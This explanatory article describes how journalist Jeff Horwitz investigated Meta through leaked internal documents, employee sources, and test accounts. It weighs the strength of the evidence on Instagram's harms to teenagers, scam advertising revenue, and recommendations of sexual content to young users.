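# How Jeff Horwitz investigates Meta: internal documents, test accounts and chatbot conversations

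## How Horwitz came to rely on insiders, 2019 to 2021

Jeff Horwitz is an investigative reporter who has covered Meta, the owner of Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, since 2019. The company was called Facebook until October 2021, and people often use that name for it when speaking of those years. Horwitz worked first for The Wall Street Journal and since mid-2025 for Reuters, and he shared the 2026 Pulitzer Prize for beat reporting. He became known for the Facebook Files, a 2021 Journal series that drew on internal documents from Frances Haugen, then a product manager at the company. His book *Broken Code* (2023) expands on the series. In later work he also set up accounts to record how Meta's systems respond, and talked with Meta's chatbots. All these methods are ways to investigate Meta even though hardly anyone outside the company can examine the software that selects what billions of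 people see.

Before covering Facebook, Horwitz spent four years at the Associated Press, working through financial records on matters such as hush-money payments and the political consultant Paul Manafort's deals in Ukraine. In *Broken Code* (Hendrix, 2023), an interview about his book of the same name, he said he would not have hired himself for the Facebook beat because he had no experience covering technology. He moved because his political stories either circulated among readers who already agreed with them or disappeared. In the book's opening chapter, reprinted in *An excerpt from Jeff Horwitz's Broken Code* (Rowe, 2023), he calls the new job a capitulation, reasoning that since social media had come to dominate the news, he might as well get paid to write about it.

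### What an outsider cannot see

A recommendation system is software that chooses and orders what each user sees, largely by predicting what the user will respond to. Horwitz described the history of Facebook's system in an interview with O'Leary (2021), in *What Does Francis Haugen Want From Facebook?*. Posts once appeared in chronological order. Engineers then began to consider whether many people had liked a post, and later whether people who behaved like the particular user had liked it. The aim was engagement, meaning clicks, likes, comments and reshares, and the posts most likely to produce it rose to the top. Horwitz told Jamali (2024), in *The ins and outs of reporting on Facebook*, that by January 2024 recommendations drove much of what users saw, including posts from accounts they did not follow.

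A user cannot tell from the screen whether a post rose in her feed because of its comments, her own past behaviour or a change that an engineer made last week. Collecting thousands of people's feeds would not settle the matter either, since those who see angry posts may be the ones who look for them. Finding the cause requires changing the product for a random share of users and comparing them with the rest, which outsiders cannot do. Horwitz told Hendrix that Meta's data scientists could do it easily, since a tenth of a percent of the users in one country would give them 50,000 subjects. *I'm in the consortium possessing the leaked Facebook documents. Let's dissolve it* (2021), by the newsletter writer Alex Kantrowitz in Nieman Lab, describes a test from the leaked documents in which Meta all but turned off the ranking of the main feed for 0.05% of users.

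Many of the people who studied harm this way worked in what Meta calls integrity, investigating and trying to reduce damage done on its platforms, from hate speech to election interference. Meta hired integrity staff in large numbers after the 2016 American election, including data scientists, engineers, economists, anthropologists and intelligence analysts. At first, Horwitz knew almost nothing of what they had learned.

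When Horwitz asked Meta in 2019 how its recommendation system worked, he was told "Absolutely not," according to Harvard Magazine. He found the company's press office of nearly four hundred people friendly but unforthcoming. Nobody there would explain how "People You May Know", the feature that suggests new friends, picked its names, or which signals made a controversial post spread. The company publicly described the feed as connecting users to "who and what matters most". Horwitz later learned that it was vague on purpose, because fuller explanations had left users in focus groups confused and uneasy.

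In 2019 Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, gave a speech on free expression at Georgetown University, and tens of thousands of users commented on the broadcast, many of them to heckle. Horwitz told Jamali that the comments on display were ones containing words such as "love" and "congratulations", and that finding the others meant extracting all 40,000 or so. Like most reporters, he had been asking what Facebook removed, but the episode led him to ask what it amplified and how. An outsider could establish from the scraped comments that a filter existed, but not who had built it or what its builders knew.

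Some former employees told Horwitz that the company's automated enforcement systems did not work as advertised, and that it knew far more about the harms of social media than it admitted. But they had left their work behind when they resigned and had little proof, so Horwitz needed a source who still worked there.

### From a LinkedIn message to Puerto Rico

Horwitz sent hundreds of notes to current employees, essentially asking how a company with such influence works and why it so often seems not to. He called one round of messages, late in 2020, "the old LinkedIn spamming approach to source building" in Stelter's *How a LinkedIn message paved the way for 'The Facebook Files'*. Nobody replied for a month. In December 2020, Meta dissolved its Civic Integrity team, which had worked to prevent manipulation of the platform around elections, and Haugen replied the same day.

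Haugen had worked on search and ranking at other technology companies before she joined Meta in 2019 to work on political misinformation. She and Horwitz discussed the affair on stage in Miami in 2022, and Hendrix (2022) transcribed the conversation in *Facebook Whistleblower Frances Haugen and WSJ Reporter Jeff Horwitz Reflect One Year On*. She said that many of her colleagues had similar doubts, but each knew that leaving would mean one fewer person working on problems that might lead to deaths. The end of her team convinced her that help had to come from outside the company.

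Before choosing Horwitz, she had read his coverage of Facebook's part in spreading Hindu nationalist violence in India. She told the New York Times, in a column reprinted by the Deccan Herald, that he was less sensationalistic than the other reporters she could have chosen. They met on a hiking trail near Oakland, where each tried to work out the other's motives. She took the code name "Sean", after a friend who had recently died.

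Progress was slow over the next months. Haugen was by then working on counter-espionage alongside former FBI agents, and security specialists had advised her to assume that her devices were compromised. She went silent for stretches, which frustrated Horwitz, and several times she nearly gave up. He helped her think through who might detect her and how. He also kept asking questions, which Haugen said showed her what the public wanted to know, because an expert can't tell what is obvious to an ordinary person.

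Haugen had moved to Puerto Rico in March 2021, partly for her health, and then learned that Meta did not allow its staff to live in an American territory. She had to return to the mainland or leave the company. She told Horwitz, who flew out and stayed much longer than he had planned. In her last weeks at Meta, she searched well beyond her own job. Although she had never worked on Instagram, she opened a 2014 slideshow that its leaders had prepared for Zuckerberg. Meta's systems kept precise records of what employees looked at, and she expected to be caught almost every morning. When the internet failed briefly, she assumed she had been. "But no one was looking," she told Vogue in a profile that Muffett (2021) reposted in *Unfriended*. She left Meta in May.

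### Questions, but not requests

On stage in 2022, Horwitz said there were two things he could not tell her. He could not say that he wanted her to do anything in particular, because the Journal would have considered that improper and he thought it a little presumptuous. He also could not say that she would be all right. People around her were predicting prison and citing Edward Snowden and Chelsea Manning, who had leaked government secrets. Horwitz privately thought this absurd, since she held no security clearance, but he was not a lawyer and could not promise her anything. He acknowledged that she was taking much more risk than he was, since at worst he would waste some effort.

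Horwitz said he had not requested that Haugen take documents, but he asked whether she had felt pushed, "Because I was pushing you." Haugen said she was grateful he had told her that they had a historic opportunity and that she had three more weeks.

Asking a source a question is different from making a request, but less different than it sounds. A reporter who asks what Meta knows about teenagers leaves the source to decide whether to look, what to copy and how much risk to accept. But the question also gives a source with access to the files something to search for, and Haugen said as much when she credited Horwitz's questions with focusing her attention. The only account of where questions ended and requests began comes from Horwitz and Haugen, who have the most reason to believe he kept to questions.

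The arrangement broadened the evidence. Haugen's expertise was in elections and foreign manipulation, and she would have collected a much narrower set of documents had she relied on that alone. Instead, she gathered documents from all over the company. The collection was not complete or random, because it held what one employee could reach in a few months on subjects that she and Horwitz judged important to the public. It can establish that Meta's researchers reached a certain finding, and often that executives heard it, but not what share of Meta's research was equally damning.

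Horwitz told Gross, in *What Leaked Internal Documents Reveal About The Damage Facebook Has Caused*, that the material consisted of research notes, presentations to executives and some of Meta's audits of its own practices. He said it came from people Meta had hired to tell it about its problems, not from employees venting about matters outside their work.

Accounts of the size of the leak conflict. Harvard Magazine gives more than 20,000 documents, while Vogue wrote of more than 20,000 scanned pages and Horwitz himself speaks of "north of 20,000 pages". The figure almost certainly refers to pages. The journalism network GIJN reports that the Haugen material in Harvard's public archive contains roughly 20,000 images and more than 800 documents, and Gizmodo, which set out to publish the papers, counted more than 1,300 documents. The two archives evidently differ in their contents or in how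 their documents were counted, but on either count the documents averaged roughly 15 to 25 pages each.

### Four months in the newsroom, and a wider release

Horwitz had told Haugen that the Journal would begin publishing within a month or six weeks, but it took four months. The reporters used part of that time to find people and facts outside the documents to supplement them. Passages from *Broken Code* collected in Goodreads' *Broken Code Quotes* describe how they divided the work. Newley Purnell and Justin Scheck found a woman whom traffickers had taken from Kenya to Saudi Arabia. Georgia Wells interviewed young women with eating disorders or anxieties about their bodies. Keach Hagey tried to identify some Polish political parties that had complained to Facebook but were not named in the documents. Horwitz concentrated on Facebook's special treatment of prominent users and its response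 to the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021.

In Puerto Rico, Horwitz and Haugen had discussed publishing one article a week over several months so that each subject would get enough attention. His editors wanted a story every day for a week, and the first appeared on 13 September 2021. Haugen evidently had some say in how the material might be published, but not the final say.

She had also given the Journal permission to publish the documents in full, but the Journal did not want to. Neither she nor Horwitz gave a reason in 2022. The paper did publish six internal documents about Instagram and teenagers on 29 September, according to Engadget's *Facebook publishes slides on how Instagram affects teen mental health* (2021). Kantrowitz wanted the whole collection made public, but he saw difficulties with the copies that other outlets later received. They were poorly redacted, some touched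 on national security, and publishers faced legal liability. The Journal's copies were unredacted, so the risk to the privacy of named employees must have been greater.

But withholding the documents meant that readers could not check a quotation against its context. Alex Stamos, Facebook's former head of security, made this complaint about other outlets' later coverage. In CJR's *On the Facebook Papers media strategy* (2021), he mocks the prospect of long articles based on one slide title and two quotations from an unreleased forty-slide deck. The objection also applies to much of the Journal's series.

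On 7 October, two days after Haugen testified to the Senate, a communications firm working with her invited Horwitz and two of his editors to a video call. Haugen offered redacted copies of the documents to a group that later grew to include 17 other American news organisations. One of the editors said it was a little awkward, and the Journal's team left before the end.

Haugen has given several reasons for the change. She had always wanted to include publications working in other languages, with the Journal keeping its exclusive in English, because she thought the worst harm fell on countries where Facebook spent least on safety. That plan stalled in July, when her partner suffered a brain injury. She also told the new group that the Journal could have published more, especially about those countries. Her press advisers had warned her that outlets left out of the story would turn on her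 and make her the story instead, though Horwitz sounded doubtful about this argument on stage. The group did little at first to meet her original aim. In late October, Kantrowitz noted that it included no publications from outside North America and Europe.

### What the leak did for later sources

Horwitz never saw the leak as a method he could repeat. At an event covered in Harvard Gazette's *Exploring the dark, puzzling inner workings of Facebook* (2021), he said that "Frances Haugen talking to me is not a functional system" for learning about such a widely used platform. Meta had begun to restrict what its employees could read before the series appeared. He told Jamali that by early 2024 it had tightened access much further, to the dismay of many of its researchers.

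Former employees, by contrast, now found it easier to talk. Before 2021 they had made claims that they could not prove, and non-disclosure agreements gave them reason to keep quiet. Now Horwitz had their work, with their names on it. He could call them, as he put it in Miami, and say, "Well, we've seen your work product already. Sorry." They no longer had to decide whether to reveal that a study existed, only whether to explain it. Their explanations were valuable to Horwitz, who had thousands of pages of research, often written for colleagues who knew the background.

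Within weeks of the first stories, Horwitz told Gross, some former staff were publicly disputing Meta's account of the series without waiting for a call, and he recognised names from the documents. He came to see this as the most hopeful result of the affair. He told Hendrix that a European regulator looking in 2017 for someone to explain how reshared posts spread would have heard "complete crickets", but that by 2023 he could name a dozen people able to do it.

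## What the internal research showed, and the dispute over it, 2021 to 2025

Horwitz's reporting draws on several kinds of internal documents, which support different conclusions. An experiment can show what a change to the product caused. A survey can show what users report, while an internal estimate is only as reliable as its assumptions. A memo records what somebody at Meta believed or argued. Much of the dispute over the Facebook Files arose because people on both sides treated survey answers as experimental results.

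### Experiments

An internal experiment on 50,000 people, the size Horwitz gave as an example, would detect a large effect but not a tiny one. If half of all users open Facebook on a given day, two groups of 50,000 treated the same way would typically differ by about 0.3 percentage points by chance. Detecting a loss of 0.1% takes much larger groups or longer tests.

Horwitz told an audience at Harvard that giving up 0.1% of daily use for "a, say, 30 percent reduction in misinformation" was "dead on arrival" at Meta, according to Harvard Magazine. He added that the company had repeatedly made such decisions. The word "say" suggests that he was describing a typical trade-off and not the result of one test. An experiment can measure the lost use and the reduction in misinformation, but to learn why executives rejected the trade-off, a reporter needs records of the decision or people who were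 in the room.

Experiments also miss effects that nobody thought to measure. Horwitz told Hendrix he was astonished to learn that, until late 2019, Meta had not automatically checked whether its growth experiments increased hate speech. Once the checks began, staff realised that six months of growth work had been undoing the integrity staff's improvements to ranking.

The leaked files describe Project Daisy, a test of hiding "like" counts, which the company ran after teenagers in focus groups said the counts made them anxious. *Facebook Knows Instagram Is Toxic For Teen Girls, Its Research Shows* (Wells, Horwitz and Seetharaman, 2021) quoted a slide prepared for Zuckerberg: "We didn't observe movements in overall well-being measures." Executives offered the feature anyway, arguing that parents and the press would like it. According to *Youth Online Harms and Project Daisy* (2023), a discussion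 paper based on the files, the prototype hid the counts from other users but still showed people the likes on their own posts. The test therefore does not show that the counts were harmless. But if the slide was right, teenagers' complaints about the counts were a poor guide to whether hiding them would help.

### What teenage girls told Instagram

The same Journal story is best known for a line that Instagram's researchers wrote on a 2019 slide: "We make body image issues worse for one in three teen girls." The researchers stated this as cause and effect, but they based it on the girls' own opinions.

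Digital Wellbeing's *The Facebook Files on Instagram Harms* gives the survey's sample as 22,410 people in six countries, aged from 13 to over 65. Instagram asked each person six yes-or-no questions, drawn at random from a list of 22 "hard life moments", about whether they had experienced these anywhere in the past 30 days. It then asked those who said yes about one of their problems, including whether the app had made it a little or a lot better or worse, or had no impact.

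Fewer than 150 teenage girls reached the question about body image, according to Facebook's *Instagram Teen Annotated Research Deck 1*, a copy of the slides with the company's comments added. Of these girls, 22% said Instagram had made things better and 45.5% said it had made no difference. The remaining third or so, fewer than 50 girls, said it had made things worse. Even a random sample of 150 would have a margin of error of 7 or 8 percentage points, and this sample was not random.

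The figures on suicide were even weaker. The Journal reported that among teenagers with suicidal thoughts, 13% of British users and 6% of American users traced them to Instagram. The figures came from another survey, of 1,296 American and 1,309 British teenagers for whom Instagram had current email addresses. Respondents ticked the feelings they had had in the past month on a list, then said whether any had started on Instagram. Facebook explained in its notes on the slides that the percentages excluded everyone who said none of their feelings had started there, which roughly doubled the estimates. Only 16 respondents had suicidal thoughts that they believed began on the app.

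On another slide, researchers had written that teenagers blamed Instagram for rising anxiety and depression and that this reaction was "unprompted". The finding came from focus groups with 40 teenagers, whom the company had recruited because they were already struggling. The discussion guide included a question about how social media might make someone's mental health worse, so the reaction may not have been unprompted.

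In *What Our Research Really Says About Teen Well-Being and Instagram*, Facebook's vice president for research, Raychoudhury (2021), argued that the work did not measure causes or show that Instagram was "toxic". On 11 of the 12 problems on the slide, all except body image, affected girls more often said that Instagram had made things better than that it had made them worse. Raychoudhury also complained that the Journal had not explicitly said that the one-in-three figure applied only to girls who already had body image issues.

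Although its headline included no caveats, the Journal's story had described the slide as a summary of research about girls "who experience the issues", a phrase readers could easily miss. The Journal also reported the finding that most teenagers could manage the effects of comparing themselves with others, and included a warning from two Facebook researchers that some samples were small and some causes unclear.

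But Raychoudhury's defence relied on the same survey, which cannot show that Instagram helps girls if users' opinions are not enough to show harm.

Independent researchers objected to asking teenagers about causes at all. Candice Odgers, a psychologist, told NPR in *Facebook's own data is not as conclusive as you think about teens* (2021) that adults and the news media have primed teenagers to believe that social media is bad for them, so most will say so. Odgers had worked on a study of 2,100 adolescents that compared their use of technology with separate measures of distress and found almost no connection. In a nationally representative survey by Vicky Rideout, who studies young people and media, 43% of respondents said that social media usually made them feel better when they were depressed, stressed or anxious, and 17% said it made them feel worse. Rideout's sample was much better than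 Instagram's, but her respondents were also judging the cause for themselves.

These criticisms dealt mainly with the 2019 surveys. The Journal had also described research from 2021, in which Facebook surveyed tens of thousands of people and matched their answers to its records of how long they had spent on Instagram and what they had seen. Using such records avoids relying on people's memories, but it does not show whether Instagram makes people unhappy or unhappy people use it more.

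*Mountains of Evidence*, published on After Babel by the social psychologist Jonathan Haidt and a colleague, gave a fuller reply. It introduces a catalogue of 31 internal Meta studies from leaks and lawsuits. It compares young people's reports of harm to witness testimony, which may be mistaken but still counts as evidence. It puts most weight on Project Mercury, an experiment in which Meta and the survey firm Nielsen asked people to stop using Meta's apps. Haidt is not a neutral judge, since he has campaigned for years against early use of social media, but an experiment is the right way to answer the complaint that evidence of cause was missing.

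Insurance Journal's *Meta Buried ‘Causal’ Evidence of Social Media Harm, Court Filings Allege* (2025) describes a Meta study in which people who gave up Facebook for a week reported less depression, anxiety, loneliness and social comparison. School districts suing Meta obtained documents about the study and allege that Meta shut it down because of what it found. Meta spokesman Andy Stone told reporters that the company stopped the study because its method was flawed, according to The American Bazaar. TechSpot reports that Meta had internally blamed the results on bad press about social media.

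That objection has some force. People who stop using Facebook know they have stopped, and they can guess how this is supposed to affect their mood. The finding is also about Facebook users in general, not teenage girls on Instagram. Still, Project Mercury is much better evidence of cause than anything in the 2019 slides, and it did not come from Haugen's leak.

### Bejar's survey and the trouble with prevalence

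Arturo Bejar led Facebook's engineering work on user safety until 2015 and returned in 2019 as a consultant to Instagram, where he worked with a team that asked users about events instead of causes. The team ran a survey in the summer of 2021, and lawyers later filed the results in court as an exhibit, Instagram (2024). The survey gave each person in a random sample of users five of 22 questions. One was "Have you ever received unwanted sexual advances on Instagram?" The possible answers were yes, during the last 7 days; yes, but longer ago; and no. The second answer let people report older incidents that they might otherwise have counted as recent.

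Bejar told the Senate in *Written Testimony of Arturo Bejar* (2023) that 13% of Instagram users aged 13 to 15 said they had received unwanted sexual advances in the past week. Horwitz reports this figure as "one in eight". Bejar had first given Meta's executives a figure of 24.4%, but he explains in *Internal Instagram and Facebook Documents* (2023) that this was the share among only the teenagers who had had some bad experience. The survey found that 54.1% of users that age had had one, and 24.4% of 54.1% is about 13%.

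Stone replied, in a Journal story reposted by afridaynews (2023), that the survey was worldwide and did not define unwanted advances precisely. Instagram's head, Adam Mosseri, testified in 2025 that self-reported surveys are "notoriously problematic", according to Claims Journal's *Meta Survey Found 19% of Young Teens on Instagram Report Unwanted Nude* (2026). The missing definition matters, since the answers could cover anything from a clumsy compliment to a demand for naked pictures. But Odgers's objection hardly applies here, because a teenager can misjudge what is making her miserable and still know that a stranger propositioned her.

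Meta preferred to measure harm by prevalence, which is views of rule-breaking content divided by all views. Horwitz told Hendrix that the company was using this measure to describe sexual exploitation as too rare to measure. Prevalence can be very low even when a large share of teenagers receive sexual advances. Suppose 100 young teenagers each see 2,000 posts and messages in a week, and 13 of them receive one sexual advance each. Even if Meta counted all 13 as violations, prevalence would be 13 in 200,000, or 0.0065%.

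In practice, Meta's prevalence measure would count far fewer advances. In the survey, 68.6% of those who had received advances said they got them in direct messages, and Horwitz said that prevalence had nothing to do with harassment there. Meta's rules were also narrow. According to an account of Bejar's work quoted by Media Matters, they did not clearly forbid adults from flooding a teenager's posts with kiss emojis.

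Users' complaints rarely led Meta to remove content. Bejar told Zuckerberg in an email on 5 October 2021 that 51% of Instagram users had a "bad or harmful experience" in a week, that 1% of those reported it, and that 2% of the reports led Meta to take the content down. Out of 10,000 people with a bad experience, 100 would complain and two would get the content removed. The 51% is less alarming than it sounds, because the 22 questions behind it also covered app crashes and seeing too many advertisements.

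### An estimate of scam revenue, and the memos around it

In November 2025, Horwitz reported for Reuters that Meta had projected that about $16 billion, or 10.1% of its 2024 revenue, would come from advertisements for scams and banned goods. The projection relied on judgments about which advertisements were suspect, not a count of proven frauds, and it included illegal gambling and banned medical products as well as scams. Another internal document put annual revenue from advertisements with clear signs of fraud at about $7 billion. The Pulitzer Prizes republished Horwitz's story among the work that won the 2026 award.

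Stone called the 10.1% figure "rough and overly-inclusive". He said Meta later found that the estimate had included many legitimate ads and that the true share was lower, but he declined to give the new number. He pointed to a 58% fall in users' reports of scam ads over 18 months. That fall could mean that there were fewer scams or that users had given up reporting them. In 2023, Meta's safety staff estimated that the company ignored or wrongly rejected 96% of valid reports of messages from fraudsters.

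Meta's managers had also used the figure to set targets, aiming to reduce the share from 10.1% to 7.3% by the end of 2025 and 6% by the end of 2026. The targets show that the estimate was more than a stray calculation, but they don't prove it was accurate, because a rough estimate can be good enough for tracking progress if the method stays the same. Without the method or the correction, outsiders know roughly what Meta believed in late 2024, but not how much it earned from these advertisements.

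In a November 2024 strategy document from the same collection, staff wrote that the company's leaders had decided to act on scam advertising only in response to impending regulation. Stone said that this was not Meta's policy. The document is good evidence that somebody involved in strategy understood the decision this way, but it may misstate what the leaders meant.

Evidence of how staff applied a policy is harder to dismiss. According to a February 2025 document, the team that vetted suspicious advertisers could not take actions costing more than 0.15% of total revenue. Its manager urged caution and wrote, "We have specific revenue guardrails." Stone said that the 0.15% came from a revenue projection and was not a hard limit, but the manager seems to have treated it as one.

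### What Broken Code added

For *Broken Code*, Horwitz could ask the researchers named in Haugen's documents how their work came about. This partly answered one of Facebook's complaints, which was that its researchers had presented the slides live to colleagues who knew the limitations and could discuss them. Someone who had been at the presentation could explain what the slides left out.

The book also describes how employees responded to internal findings. In one of Haugen's documents, a data scientist told colleagues that half of all activity on friend requests came from people sending more than 100 a day. Horwitz saw this as obvious spam, and the company had been building tools to encourage it. The colleagues asked for proof that it was a problem and suggested that people in developing countries might have a different idea of friendship.

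Some of the book's claims depend on one person's account of what another said. Horwitz reports that after the 2020 election Zuckerberg ordered staff to stop even studying groups that were trying to discredit the result. Samidh Chakrabarti, who led the Civic Integrity team, wrote to Meta's human resources department that Guy Rosen, the head of integrity, had told him the reason was that knowing about the problem would create pressure to act. The memo is specific and was written at the time, but it is still Chakrabarti's version of what Rosen said. Reporters can use interviews to check such an account against other people's memories, but interviews favour the views of those willing to talk, and Horwitz acknowledges that Meta had angered and demoralised many of the researchers it later laid off.

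### Who chose the documents

Stone has said that the documents Reuters saw "present a selective view". Nearly all the evidence available to outsiders is selective. Haugen chose what to copy, partly in response to Horwitz's questions, and the Journal's reporters chose what to quote. In the later lawsuits, lawyers seeking damages chose the passages for their filings. Before anything leaked, Instagram's researchers had already concentrated on bad experiences, because their job was to find things to fix. Raychoudhury wrote that this was why the slides highlighted the worst results.

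Selection has also worked in Meta's favour. Sattizahn (2025), a former Meta researcher, told senators that after Haugen's leak the company's lawyers edited nearly every research report he published there. He said they had often told him that studies were too risky to carry out, or that he must change them to collect less incriminating data. If he is right, later documents may understate what the researchers found, and the absence of a damning study is weak evidence that there was no harm.

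The obvious remedy would be to let outsiders repeat the analysis. The slides give totals and percentages, not each person's answers, and nobody outside Meta can match those answers to what people saw on the app. CJR reported in 2023 that Meta had shared little usable data with academics, that some of what it shared was flawed, and that it had disabled the accounts of researchers who tried to collect their own. The main exception was a project on the 2020 American election. Meta launched and funded that project and gave social scientists user data for it. Meta could answer the charge of selectivity by releasing more. It published two annotated slide decks in September 2021, but according to The Verge Today's *Facebook instagram mental health research pdfs documents*, Horwitz said it did so minutes after the Journal gave an hour's notice of its own plans to publish.

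A selective sample of documents cannot support a conclusion about Meta's research as a whole. Selection matters much less for establishing what Meta knew and when, because a single authentic, dated document can show that someone received a warning, even if many favorable documents remain unpublished.

The dates of the research on teenage girls are fairly clear. Researchers shared the "one in three" slide inside the company in November 2019, and staff cited the research on teenagers in a presentation to Zuckerberg in 2020. When Congress asked him about children's mental health in March 2021, he mentioned research showing that social apps can have benefits. That August, two senators asked for the company's internal studies. Facebook sent a six-page reply that did not include them. It wrote that it knew of no consensus on how much screen time was too much, which may well have been true but did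 not tell the senators what its own researchers had found.

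## Test accounts and test ads, 2023 to 2025

Reporters get internal documents only when somebody inside Meta decides to share them, and the documents describe Meta's products as they were when an employee wrote about them. By 2023 Horwitz and his colleagues were also publishing evidence they could produce themselves. A test account, which academics call a sock puppet, is one that a reporter or researcher opens to record how a platform responds. The tester chooses an age, sets a rule for what to follow or watch, and notes what the platform then recommends. For comparison, the tester can run another account that differs only in age, or apply the same rule on another platform.

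### Sellers and followers on Instagram

Horwitz and Blunt (2023) reported in *Instagram Connects Vast Pedophile Network* that Instagram's recommendations helped connect sellers of child sexual abuse material with buyers. When researchers used test accounts to view a single account in the network, Instagram immediately suggested apparent sellers and buyers. Following a handful of these suggestions was enough to fill the test accounts with content that sexualised children.

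The figures for the network's size came from the Stanford Internet Observatory, a university group that studied abuse of social media. The Journal gave the group a list of sellers' hashtags and terms, and it found 405 apparent sellers on Instagram, ostensibly children selling images of themselves, and 128 on Twitter. David Thiel, the group's chief technologist, said in the Stanford Law School podcast episode *An Investigation into Self-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material Networks on Social Media* that the researchers had mostly searched for hashtags and mapped who followed whom. Their count shows that the network existed and was easy to find, while the test accounts show that Instagram would lead a newcomer into it. Nobody outside Meta could tell how many real buyers had arrived that way.

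Brian Levine, who directs a laboratory on child exploitation at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, checked again after Meta had begun removing the accounts. He viewed some of the remaining sellers, and Instagram recommended new ones.

Meta acknowledged enforcement failures and set up a task force. It also said that users saw child exploitation in less than one in 10,000 posts viewed. Stamos, who by then led the Stanford group, said prevalence was the wrong measure. He argued that it suits hate speech, which a platform tries to keep away from people who don't want to see it. Buyers and sellers of child exploitation material look for each other, and the harm is the same whether or not other users notice them. Outsiders could see that users' reports of child abuse went unanswered, but not why. Meta discovered that a software fault had kept it from processing many of them.

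The Stanford Internet Observatory looked again later in 2023 and reported in *An update on the SG-CSAM ecosystem* that Instagram now blocked search results it had previously shown behind a warning. The researchers still found 162 likely sellers, most of them in a single week. The original search had taken months, so the lower number is not evidence that the network had shrunk.

In November 2023, The Wall Street Journal published *Instagram’s algorithm delivers toxic video mix to adults who follow children*, which described a test of Reels, Instagram's stream of short videos. The reporters ran the test after noticing that the followers of young gymnasts, cheerleaders and influencers on Instagram often included large numbers of adult men, many of whom also followed sexual content. They set up adult accounts on newly bought devices and at first followed only the young people. Reels showed these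 accounts adult sexual videos and risqué footage of children, interspersed with advertisements for major brands. When the reporters also followed some of the young people's followers, the recommendations became more disturbing.

Adding the followers later was useful because it showed that following the children was enough to start the sexual recommendations. The Canadian Centre for Child Protection ran similar tests separately and got similar results. To explain the results, experts who spoke to the Journal inferred that Meta's software had probably detected a pattern in the behaviour of earlier followers, some of whom wanted sexual videos of children.

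Meta replied that the tests produced a "manufactured experience" unlike what billions of users see. It did not explain why its software had combined these videos. The Journal had told Meta about its results in August, and both testers kept finding the problem in the following months.

### Accounts for 13-year-olds

The 2024 investigation tested the age setting itself. Meta had announced in January that it would restrict what teenagers saw, and those under 16 were not supposed to see sexually explicit content at all. The Wall Street Journal's *Instagram Recommends Sexual Videos to Accounts for 13-Year-Olds, Tests Show* (2024) describes more than a dozen manual tests, run separately by the newspaper and by Laura Edelson, a computer scientist at Northeastern University. The work took seven months and ended in June.

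The testers registered each new account as a 13-year-old's and opened Reels. They did not follow, search for or like anything. They scrolled past comedy, cars and stunts but watched mildly suggestive videos, such as a woman dancing, to the end. Videos from adult sex-content creators began to appear in as little as three minutes. In less than 20 minutes, promotions for such creators dominated the feeds. In June, the Journal ran another test with a new account, watching only recommended videos that featured women. Instagram showed it explicit sexual content within half an hour.

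Because Edelson ran tests too, the result was less likely to have come from one reporter's phone or habits, though she used a similar method and any flaw in it would have affected her results as well. Instagram showed videos from adult creators to her adult accounts at about the same rate as to the teenage accounts, so the age setting seemed to make little difference.

Neither TikTok nor Snapchat recommended such a feed to new teenage accounts. TikTok showed more racy videos to adult accounts that lingered on them, but almost never showed any to teenage accounts that behaved the same way, even when a tester searched for adult creators, followed them and liked their videos. This is the best evidence that the viewing rule alone did not produce the Instagram result, because the same odd rule did not produce such a feed for teenage accounts on TikTok.

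Former employees told the Journal that Meta's safety staff ran similar tests in 2021 and got similar results. A 2022 internal analysis found that teenagers came across more rule-breaking content than users over 30 did. They saw 4.1 times as much bullying, three times as much banned nudity and 1.7 times as much violence.

### "An artificial experiment"

Stone called the 2024 tests "an artificial experiment that doesn't match the reality of how teens use Instagram." He had a point, since few 13-year-olds would open a new account and use it only to watch suggestive videos, skipping everything else. How much this matters depends on what the test is meant to measure.

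Morosini, Cen and colleagues (2026), in *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale*, give an exact definition of what a comparison like Edelson's measures. Let π be the account's behaviour, s the age that the platform sees, and Y the outcome, here the share of the feed that comes from adult creators. The effect of age is

E[Y | s = 13, π] − E[Y | s = adult, π]

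or the average outcome for accounts registered as 13, minus the average for adult accounts that behave in the same way. Edelson found this difference to be small on Instagram, but only for one π. Other behaviour might give another answer. Morosini and colleagues ran 1,120 accounts on X, each under the control of an AI model playing one of 14 personas, and varied the age, gender or location that the platform saw. On average, these changes made little difference, but for particular personas they increased or reduced certain kinds of content.

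Estimating what real teenagers see requires knowing how many of them behave in each way and what Instagram shows each group. The Journal's tests covered only one group, young teenagers who linger on suggestive videos. If one in 50 does this, the finding applies to 20 times as many children as it would if one in 1,000 did. Meta has the viewing records needed to determine how many do.

Researchers have shown how far a test account can mislead on this point. Horta Ribeiro, Veselovsky and West (2023), in *The Amplification Paradox in Recommender Systems*, tried to explain why automated accounts that blindly follow recommendations reach extreme content, while studies of real users find that recommendations are not the main route to it. In their simulation, most users skipped recommended niche content because they disliked it, and the software could learn to recommend it less. *Causally estimating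 the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots* (2023) compares bots that copied real users' viewing histories with bots that switched to following recommendations. On average, relying on the recommendations led to less partisan viewing than the users had chosen for themselves.

These findings weaken any claim that Instagram's recommendations are the main reason teenagers watch sexual videos, but they do less to weaken what the Journal reported. Reels plays the next video without the viewer choosing it, so a child may see at least the start of something she would never have picked. Meta's rule for users under 16 also had no exception for those who linger on a video. A handful of accounts can show that Meta was breaking its own rule, much as a few test purchases can show that a shop sells alcohol to children.

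Meta repeated the objection with figures in 2025, after it had introduced Teen Accounts, a version of Instagram with stricter default settings. Five testers aged 18 to 22 used accounts for imaginary teenagers for two weeks, and all five received sexual content, according to The Washington Post's *Gen Z users and a dad tested Instagram Teen Accounts* (2025). Meta said that the testers were biased, and that the 61 items they had identified as sensitive made up less than 0.3% of what they would have seen. That percentage implies more than 20,000 items. The testers each scrolled for no more than an hour a day, or 70 hours in total, so Meta must have assumed that they saw a new item at least every 12 seconds or so. That is plausible, but it means the 0.3% is an estimate. The figure also came from the same artificial accounts that Meta was criticising, so it wouldn't apply to teenagers in general.

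Chance also complicates these tests, because two identical accounts do not receive identical feeds. Researchers now often run duplicate accounts to see how much feeds vary when age and behaviour are the same, as *From Scroll to Sale* (2026) did for TikTok advertising. The Journal's and Edelson's repeated tests made a fluke less likely, but a dozen or so accounts are too few to estimate a rate precisely.

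Results also go out of date. Mosnar, Tibensky and colleagues (2025) repeated earlier studies after more than three years in *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* and found that the situation had changed significantly. Small choices, such as a slightly different topic of interest, could also alter the findings. New accounts may also be a poor guide to older ones. *The DSA's Blind Spot* (2026) points out that platforms adjust their recommendations over time and that real adolescents have several interests at once.

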